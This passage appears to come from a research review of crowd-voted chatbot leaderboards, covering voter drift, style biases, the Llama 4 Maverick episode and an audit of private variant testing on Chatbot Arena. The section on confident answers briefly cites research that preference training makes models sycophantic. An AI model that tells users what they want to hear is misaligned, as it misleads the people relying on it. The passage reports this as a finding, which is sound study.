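The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed. Among the remaining votes for a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat at about 66.5% over seven months of 2024, even as "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The estimated change in the stronger model's share was zero, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9 over the whole period. In 2023, when there was much less data, that share first fell by several points.

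Chen and colleagues explain the split with an acceptance threshold. Suppose a voter sees one answer as a 6 out of 10 and the other as a 4. With a threshold of 5, she votes for the first. If her threshold later rises to 7, she chooses "both are bad", although she still thinks the first answer is better.

Across all battles, including those with new models, voters chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the average model gained 245 points, enough to win about 78% of the time against the average model from the start. Voters had apparently come to expect much more, since they rejected both answers about as often even though the models were much better.

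### Prompts, hidden changes and new voters

Harder prompts, undisclosed changes to models that kept the same names, a new page design or different voters could also have produced harsher verdicts. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on subsets of votes and with extra controls.

| Votes analysed | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
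| All votes, adjusted for prompt language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with public weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
| All votes, allowing a jump at each of 56 changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier over time | 1.90 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair | 2.30 |
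| First vote from each identifier, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise remains in every test in the table, but several of the estimates are well below 1.71, so prompts, model changes or the interface may account for part of it. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had a stable answer length. The best test would compare verdicts on identical prompts, but this was impossible because the log contains no text. Votes on frequently repeated prompts showed a similar rise of 1.61 points, but there were too few of these votes to rule out no change.

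The drift also appeared in 17 of the 18 models with many votes, each of which had a significant rise on its own pairs. The average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. It fell to 0.19 when Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it. If companies had quietly weakened particular models, votes on other models would not have predicted the rise so well.

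It is less certain that individuals became harsher. LMSYS made the voter identifiers from network addresses. A family, an office or a university can share an address, one person can vote from several, and internet providers can reassign old addresses to new customers. The "same voter" in the table may therefore be several people, and a change in who votes could look like a change of mind. The same-pair estimate also comes from only 1,292 identifiers. Some "first" votes will have come from people who had already voted from another address, and people who arrived in 2024 may have differed from earlier visitors in other ways besides their experience of AI.

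### Why this looks like rising standards and not fatigue

Fatigue should build up during a session and disappear after rest, but this change continued for more than a year. It was also present in visitors' first recorded votes, before most of them had a chance to tire of voting. Tired people should also find it harder to tell good answers from bad, which would pull the stronger model's share of decisive votes towards 50%, but that share did not move in 2024.

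Within the same calendar month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". Fatigue could contribute to this, as could practice at spotting flaws or a tendency for demanding people to keep coming back. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduced the rise within identifiers only from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next. This suggests standards rise slowly, perhaps as people get used to better AI everywhere. Chen and colleagues could not measure what other AI the voters had used, or tell from the votes whether people demanded more or just noticed more mistakes. The data end in August 2024, so the rate at which standards rise may have changed since.

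Rising standards can still affect Arena-style scores when the fit counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes, but raters choose "both are bad" more often, so the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. The stronger model's lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. The order stays the same, but the new gap can't be compared directly with the old one.

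An organiser who wants to compare satisfaction across years can keep some unchanged models in battles and subtract the drift in the verdicts on them. Showing the same saved answers again would be stricter, because the prompts would stay fixed too. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking in every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Asking both questions would separate preference from standards, but it would be more work for volunteers. Keeping unchanged models in battles would also use some of their votes on models that few people still use.

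## What sways a vote besides the quality of the answer

Voters may favour an answer because it is long, neatly laid out or confidently worded. Some researchers fit a regression to votes from real battles to see which features go with winning, but a feature may go with winning only because better answers tend to have it. Others run experiments, changing one feature of an answer while trying to keep its content the same, so that any change in people's judgements comes from that feature.

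### Length, layout and tone in Arena's votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the post that introduced style control, estimated how strongly length and formatting were associated with winning in Chatbot Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added emoji and tone. The table converts these estimates to points on the Arena scale. Each figure is the advantage associated with exceeding the opponent on a feature by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. The conversion assumes that both analyses rescaled the features in the usual way, to a standard deviation of one.

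| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 41 |
| Lists | 5 | 3 |
| Headings | 4 | 5 |
| Bold text | 3 | 2 |
| Emoji | not included | -1 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 5 |
| Neutral tone | not included | -4 |
| Negative tone | not included | -7 |

Length has by far the largest effect, at 43 points, which is enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. The formatting effects look small partly because they were estimated together with length. When LMSYS left length out, the estimate for lists rose from 5 points to 19, because long answers contain more lists.

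These adjustments moved some models a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Chatbot Arena still used shared ranks, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, which suggests it had lost more votes because of its plain layout than because of its brevity. The pattern was similar on a subset of hard prompts, where Grok 2 mini fell from 5th to 13th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

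LMArena had the model Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of the answers in each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length or for which models were competing. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena's post *Sentiment Control* attributes this to people who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

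The labels also mix an answer's tone with its content. One of LMArena's examples of a "very negative" answer says that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The reply is curt but correct. If users dislike hearing that their question rests on a mistake, that will show up in the regression as a dislike of negative tone.

### Slower answers on SEAL Showdown

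Scale AI found a strong association between length and votes on its SEAL Showdown leaderboard, where users vote during ordinary chats. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If left and right are interchangeable, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner at that gap. However, a gap of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, is far larger than most pairs would have. The figures also do not separate a preference for longer answers from the quality of the models that write them.

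Scale AI's regression includes loading time as well as length and formatting, because users watch both answers appear as the models write them and can see which is slower. Slower answers won more often, even after the adjustments for length and formatting.

| Model | Original rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
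| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length adjustment. Claude Opus 4.1 in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, fell from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, but only to third when it adjusted for all three features. So a model's place can depend on which features the organiser adjusts for, even when the votes are the same.

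### Battles inserted into ordinary chats

Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting votes from these battles on 12 May and said it would add the earlier ones over the following month. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards those battles, so every vote it counts from this source picks one model over the other.

Arena added two terms to its fit to correct for biases in these votes towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation. It did not publish the size of either effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much the correction changed.

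A preference for the answer on the left has little effect on the ratings if the site puts each model on either side at random. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and being on the left is worth 50 points. A wins about 70% of decisive votes when it is on the left and 57% when it is on the right. The average is 63.7%, which corresponds to a lead of 98 points.

The same-organisation advantage does not cancel in this way, because people choose some companies' models for direct chats much more often than others. Suppose the advantage is 50 points. If company X's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of the converted chats and company Y's models in 10%, X's models would gain about 15 points on Y's in those battles. Without a correction, popularity in direct chat would raise a company's scores.

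However, the advantage may be partly fair. Someone who chose a company's model may like how that company's models write, and a model from the same family may continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena's term removes both effects, along with any habit of sticking with the familiar. That makes sense for ranking models for people in general, but someone who already uses one company's models might want to know how well its next model would continue their chats.

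### Citations in search answers

Answers that draw on web search also show links to their sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on 13 search models from March to May 2025. By the same conversion as before, an advantage of one standard deviation in the number of citations corresponded to about 36 points, and the same advantage in length to about 58.

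Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the answers' claims. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations were associated with an advantage of about 50 points, and irrelevant ones with an advantage of about 47. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that users do not distinguish supporting from irrelevant citations.

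That is plausible, since a voter would have to open the links to find out, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. An answer with more citations of any kind probably also makes more claims, and voters may have wanted the extra information. Citing Wikipedia went with a disadvantage of about 12 points. When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for one about current events, so the disadvantage may not reflect prejudice against the source.

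*Search Arena* also includes a small experiment on whether web search improves answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in text battles against itself, with web search switched on for one side only. They hid the search version's citations so that these would not influence the vote. The search version won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245, which shows no overall difference. Because no voters saw the same answers with the links left in, the experiment does not show whether citations sway votes.

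### Experiments with false and confident answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Half the versions had about 100 words and half about 50. Some had deliberate factual errors, some had deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes, and some had neither. A crowd of 377 paid workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of them.

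| Version | Crowd's Elo score | Experts' Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd scored long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, while the experts scored them 137 points below. The errors were obvious; one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Careless clicking cannot explain why the crowd ranked the long answers higher, because random votes shrink the gaps between versions without reversing them. The experts' scores are less precise, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

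In Wu and Aji's study, the crowd rated the long version of a correct answer 121 points above the short one, so the long version would be expected to win about two-thirds of the time. Length may not be the only cause, because an answer with half the words usually contains less information. The study also doesn't settle whether people favour the first answer they see, because Wu and Aji write in one place that the crowd was almost unbiased and in another that it clearly preferred the first answer.

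Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly change the crowd's. A separate question about accuracy evidently does not help much if raters don't check the facts.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five models hidden instructions, such as to respond authoritatively or cautiously. Paid raters marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

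| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Raters found errors less often in authoritative answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found them at least as often. Raters found errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

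The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content varied along with the wording. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the error rates are imprecise. A cleaner test would take one answer with a known error and change only phrases such as "certainly" and "I think".

Separate raters, who scored overall quality from one to five, gave the cautious answers the lowest scores and the authoritative ones slightly higher scores than normal. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had found that refusing to answer lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Disliking an answer could also affect how raters judged its facts. When shown an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factually accurate, although they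 had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question.

Both experiments used models from 2023, so their error rates do not describe current ones. Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a voter to spot.

Neither experiment varied flattery. The tone regression comes closest, but it cannot separate compliments from general cheerfulness. Hosking and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others from the same year, which found that training models to suit human preferences can make them less truthful and more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. This is a reason to expect that flattery wins votes, but it does not show how large the effect is. An organiser could measure the effect by adding a sentence of praise to a random half of otherwise identical answers.

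### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights, but the Arena score Meta advertised belonged to a different version. In a statement on 8 April (reproduced in Willison, 2025), Arena described the version used in its battles as "a customized model to optimize for human preference." It said Meta should have made this clearer and that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies.

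Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced, attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". But the announcement listed the figure among claims about Maverick's performance, so a reader could easily take it for the released model's score. According to AINews, Meta replied that it often explores several variants of a model and that this one was optimised for chat.

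The downloadable version was in 32nd place by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

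The case shows that a developer can tune a model for Arena's voters and get a higher score than its released model does, separate from any gain from submitting many private versions. Style may not explain the whole difference, because the tuning may also have changed what the answers said. The fall to 32nd place exaggerates the gap, since The Decoder noted that score differences between models were often marginal.

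LMArena's tone analysis provides some evidence that style contributed to the experimental Maverick's rank. The model dropped in rank when the organisers adjusted for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, although emoji had almost no separate effect in that analysis.

### Does style control remove too much?

Style control may deduct points that a model earned with a fuller or clearer answer. Arena's regression cannot show whether this happens, because it includes length but has no measure of useful content.

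Suppose b is the effect of length for its own sake, and c is the effect of one unit of useful content. If each extra unit of length brings k extra units of useful content, the regression's estimate of the length effect will be

g = b + c × k

In the August 2024 analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in answer length was associated with a gain of 43 points. This could happen if voters were simply impressed by long answers and gave no weight to content, or if they cared only about content and longer answers contained more of it. In both cases, style control would take 43 points from a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. That correction would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. More votes would make the 43-point estimate more precise but would not show how much of it comes from length itself and how much from content.

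The deduction could also be too small. If the longer of two answers usually rambles more, k is negative, and the true bias towards length is greater than 43 points.

Leaving a measure out of the fit can greatly change the other estimates. The estimated effect of lists fell from 19 points to 5 when length was added, because much of the apparent effect was associated with length. The estimated effect of length might also shrink if an organiser could count the useful points in each answer and add that count to the fit.

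Some evidence suggests that voters prefer longer answers partly because those answers are better. *Search Arena* estimated a length effect of only about 27 points for prompts that asked for a simple fact, less than half the overall figure. If voters liked length for its own sake, the effect would probably vary less between kinds of prompt, although padding may also be easier to notice in an answer to a simple question.

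Loading time raises the same problem. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may really have thought more carefully. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without thinking mode, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but not on easy ones. Adjusting for loading time can therefore remove part of the real benefit of thinking, along with any bias that waiting creates.

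In Wu and Aji's experiment, by contrast, the crowd preferred long answers full of major errors to short correct ones, though the extra words hardly made those answers better. Voters probably reward both useful detail and length itself, but no study covered here measures how much each matters on Arena.

An experiment could show more than a regression about what sways votes, especially about the effect of layout. An organiser could show half the voters a text with headings and lists, and the other half the same text in plain paragraphs. If the formatted version won more often, the formatting must have caused it. The organiser would still have to test whether the formatting helped readers, for instance by timing how long they took to find a particular fact. Length is harder to test because adding words without adding content usually makes an answer worse.

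Even then, the right adjustment depends on what the reader wants from the leaderboard. Answers from OpenAI's o3 often lacked formatting, and Scale AI showed them as they were. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. The adjusted rank is more useful to a company building a product on o3, because it can ask the model for headings, while the unadjusted rank is more useful to someone who will read the answers as they come. Publishing both, as LMSYS did when it introduced style control, lets readers choose.

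Style control also cannot correct for errors that voters did not penalize. In Wu and Aji's study, the correct answers and those with several major errors were both about 100 words long, so adjusting for length would not change the gap between their scores. The correct answers scored 66 points higher among the crowd and 270 points higher among the experts.

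## Audits of how labs and platforms behave

Style control adjusts for how an answer looks, but a score also depends on things developers and the platform do that voters don't see. A developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or train on the prompts that visitors type. The platform decides how often each model appears and who receives the conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited these practices on Chatbot Arena. LMArena, the company that runs the platform, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which disputes several of the findings.

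### What the auditors had to work with

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the audit after noticing that Cohere's Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. When they asked the organisers in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased models at once. Singh and colleagues disclose this history. Their reasoning should be checked because they have an interest in the outcome, but that interest doesn't make their data wrong.

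They combined four sources, which together covered 243 public models from 42 developers.

| Source | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Past battles, mostly from public releases | About 2 million | April 2023 to January 2025 |
| Battles the researchers collected from the site | 5,800 | January to March 2025 |
| Prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 | November 2024 to April 2025 |
| Records from old versions of the leaderboard | 14,300 | January 2024 to April 2025 |

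The two most disputed findings, on private testing and unequal sampling, are based on the 5,800 collected battles. Singh and colleagues had no better source for private testing, because the organisers remove battles with unreleased models from the data they publish.

### Twenty-seven unreleased models

Singh and colleagues repeatedly asked each unreleased model that appeared under a codename which company had made it, and recorded the answers. They attributed 27 models to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for questions about images, which brought Meta's total to 43.

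This method can miscount. The developer named in a model's output is sometimes wrong, and a model that another group built on Meta's public weights might well be counted as Meta's. The sample could also have missed models that rarely appeared. But LMArena did not contest the figure of 27 in its reply, and a few errors would not change the finding that one company tested far more variants than most.

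Singh and colleagues suspect the practice began before the period they sampled. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models from scratch within a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. This timing doesn't show whether luck raised the scores of the models it released.

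The researchers called private testing of many variants an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

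The Cohere figure is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because Cohere had submitted at least some of those models for the audit. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy had not made the option clear, and it was of little use to developers who did not know about it.

### How picking the best score inflates it

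Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,400. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so some land a little above 1,400 and others a little below. The developer publishes the highest. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the leaderboard shows about 1,415 instead of 1,400.

This error is selection bias, and it comes from choosing one of the ten scores because it was high. Every vote was honest, and each score is a fair estimate on its own.

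The size of the error depends on how many variants there are and how precisely the platform has measured them. Judging by the margins on Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 900 votes per variant, and one of 5 points to roughly 3,500.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error with a standard error of 10 | Average error with a standard error of 5 |
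|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees with the bottom right of the table. The company called such gains minimal, but they matter on a crowded leaderboard. In September 2026, only 12 points separated tenth place from twenty-second on the text leaderboard.

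Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the variants' scores, which determined the result. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what sampling error produces even with only 1,000 votes per variant. A spread that wide would mean the variants really differed in strength, so part of the developer's gain would come from picking a stronger model rather than from luck.

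### When the best variant really is better

Developers often finish training with several candidates that have different strengths. Suppose ten candidates have true scores that vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurements again have a standard error of 10. The highest measured score will be about 22 points above the candidates' average. Half of that lead is measurement error, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters.

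If the developer releases the winning candidate, its score should fall by about 11 points as new votes come in but stay about 11 points above the average candidate's. With more votes per candidate, luck accounts for a smaller share of the winner's lead. LMArena defended private testing on these grounds, arguing that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find one.

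That answers the charge of false scores better than the charge of unfairness. Singh and colleagues also simulated two developers with similar models. The developer with the slightly weaker models tested several variants and published the best, and it finished ahead of the other, which submitted only one model. The published score can be accurate for the winning variant and still mislead readers about which company generally makes better models. A reader who wants to use that variant is not misled, provided it is the one the company sells.

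The real part of the gain also reflects only one group of voters and one mix of prompts. A developer who chooses between candidates by Arena score will tend to pick the one whose writing style those voters prefer, even if another is more accurate. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was an extreme case of this.

### Two entries for one model

To test private submission on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B in March 2025 without telling the organisers. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release.

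| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1,069 (+19/-23) | 1,052 (+21/-22) | 4 |
| Different versions, 32B | 1,097 (+29/-25) | 1,059 (+18/-23) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by statistical noise. That was correct, since two identical models with margins this wide would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But noise alone is enough to cause selection bias, and a developer allowed to keep the higher score would have moved past four rivals without improving its model.

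The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Some of the gap is therefore probably a real difference in how much voters liked the versions. The experiment shows that choosing between entries can change a rank, but two pairs of models are too few to estimate how much developers typically gain.

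### Unequal battles and unequal data

Singh and colleagues measured how often each developer's models appeared. For each developer, they took the model with the largest share of battles on any single day.

| Developer | Highest share of one day's battles |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These maximums are subject to selection bias. The collected battles averaged only about 65 a day over the three months, so a model with a true sampling rate of 10% could easily reach 20% on its highest day. Companies with more models also had more chances to record a high figure. But chance can hardly explain a tenfold difference between Google and Reka.

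LMArena did not deny the imbalance. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles don't raise a model's expected score, but they make the score more precise and give the developer more prompts.

The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as Stanford, Princeton, UC Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI combined. Part of the difference reflects how many models each group entered. The roughly 119 proprietary models received 61.4% of the data and the 124 open ones received 38.6%, so an average proprietary model received about two-thirds more than an average open one.

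LMArena put the open models' share at 40.9% and attributed a figure of 8.8% to Singh and colleagues. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues counted 41 fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from 83 "open-weight" models such as Llama and Gemma, with 29.7%. Together, the two groups account for 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

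Testing more variants gives a developer more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant in battles and 19.4% when it had three. A developer also gets more data if it hosts its own model, because it sees every prompt Arena sends to that model. Developers that relied on another company's servers had to ask Arena for a share, which the policy at the time limited to 20% of the data involving their models.

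### Training on arena data

Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because visitors repeat them. In an average month, about 20% of the prompts Cohere received were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-matches. A company with last month's prompts therefore already has a small share of the prompts that will be used next month, and a good sample of what the rest will be like.

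To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version was trained on about 166,000 examples, and the versions differed only in how many of those examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then judged each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

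| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, equivalent to going from about 205 Elo points behind Llama to level with it. Its MMLU score did not improve.

LMArena objected that this experiment could not show a 112% gain on Arena because no person had voted in it. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation is for models in general. It might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data, because the model could learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people would.

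Singh and colleagues interpret the experiment's result as overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to Arena's prompts and tastes without becoming better in general. The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence for this, because a multiple-choice exam does not measure conversational ability. Arena's data might have taught the model to answer real people's questions better than Cohere's own data did. Testing the three versions on open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have distinguished between the two explanations.

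The researchers did not show that any company had trained on Arena data to climb the leaderboard, but they argue that the stakes make it likely. They also argue that a developer can benefit without training on the conversations directly, for instance by using them to decide how much code or mathematics to include in its training data.

### Models that stop appearing

Arena regularly retires models from battles. Its code listed 47 of the 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025. They describe all 205 as "silently deprecated", although that total seems to include the 47 listed models. That would leave 158 unannounced removals, about two-thirds of the public models.

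The platform had removed 89% of fully open-source models and 88% of open-weight models, slightly higher shares than the 80% for proprietary models. Some removals are unavoidable, because a platform can't test a model that nobody hosts any longer.

Retiring models can distort scores if the mix of prompts later changes, as Arena's did. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired in 2023 would never get credit for it. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 battles. When they retired one model halfway through, just as the second task took over, the final order of all four changed. However, they made the contrast between the tasks extreme. One model beat the retired one 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, a swing of more than 600 rating points.

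They also warned that retiring many models could split the leaderboard into groups of models with no comparisons between them. A second simulation, with seven models, showed how sparse comparisons can scramble the ranking. The audit does not show that this had happened on Arena. In Ameli and colleagues' data, 42% of possible pairs had been compared directly, far more than needed to link the models.

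### Which charges the current rules meet

In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, to keep a clear record of retired models, and to put a warning label on scores from private tests. It has since done all three and added rules about the identity of the released model.

| Charge | Arena's current rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky private score goes on the leaderboard | The score is "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release | Arena gives no number of votes and does not specify whether old votes drop out |
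| Poor private results disappear | A developer may withdraw an unreleased model, and only the developer sees the result | The whole charge |
| Some companies test far more variants | Every developer may test several, if there is capacity | No limit, and no published count |
| The tested model may differ from the released one | For early releases on Arena, the developer confirms in writing that they are identical | Arena relies mainly on the developer's word |
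| Models vanish without notice | A public list records every retired model | Arena keeps wide discretion over which to retire |
| Some models appear far more often | Public models' chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments | Arena doesn't publish the adjustments |
| Large companies get more data | Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers | The whole charge |

Fresh votes are the best remedy for selection bias because they played no part in choosing the model. How well they work depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If a score is 15 points too high after 900 votes, pooling those votes with 2,000 fresh ones would cut the error to about 5 points, while counting only votes cast since the release date would remove it at once. LMArena originally promised to require 2,000 fresh votes when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The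 adopted rule also covers developers who tested fewer models, but it sets no minimum number of fresh votes.

On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined those leaderboards between 10 and 15 June, so the change discarded its first few weeks of votes. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

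Arena enforces its rule on identical models by removing a model from the leaderboard if it determines that the released version differs from the one it tested. The model stays off until Arena can evaluate the new version. The written confirmation applies only to models that debut on Arena shortly before their general release. For other private tests, the fresh votes offer a partial check. With 3,000 votes for each version, a released model that scored 50 points below its codenamed version would almost certainly be a different model or have been tested on very different prompts, but a 10-point drop would not prove either.

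Arena has rejected, or at least not adopted, the two reforms that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent. They wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and strictly limit variants, for example to three at a time for each developer. Publishing every result would let readers correct for selection, since they could see whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27. But it would also expose unfinished work to competitors, which might lead companies to stop testing early versions in public. Publishing only the number of variants behind each release would mostly avoid these problems.

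The researchers also wanted Arena to select models by the adaptive method that its founders had proposed in 2024. This is less important for the ranking, because in the founders' simulation the method saved only about 5% of the votes needed for overall scores. The researchers also proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each group of models (proprietary, open-weight and open-source). Arena's current retirement criteria are looser than the ones they criticised as impossible to audit. The older policy set a minimum of 3,000 votes, while the current one gives examples of reasons to retire a model, such as a newer model in the same series or cheaper and better alternatives.

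Arena's data cleaning makes it less useful for developers to prepare a model for common prompts. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts. The filter counts only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Developers can still learn from Arena's data what kinds of answer its voters prefer.

### Votes cast to move a ranking

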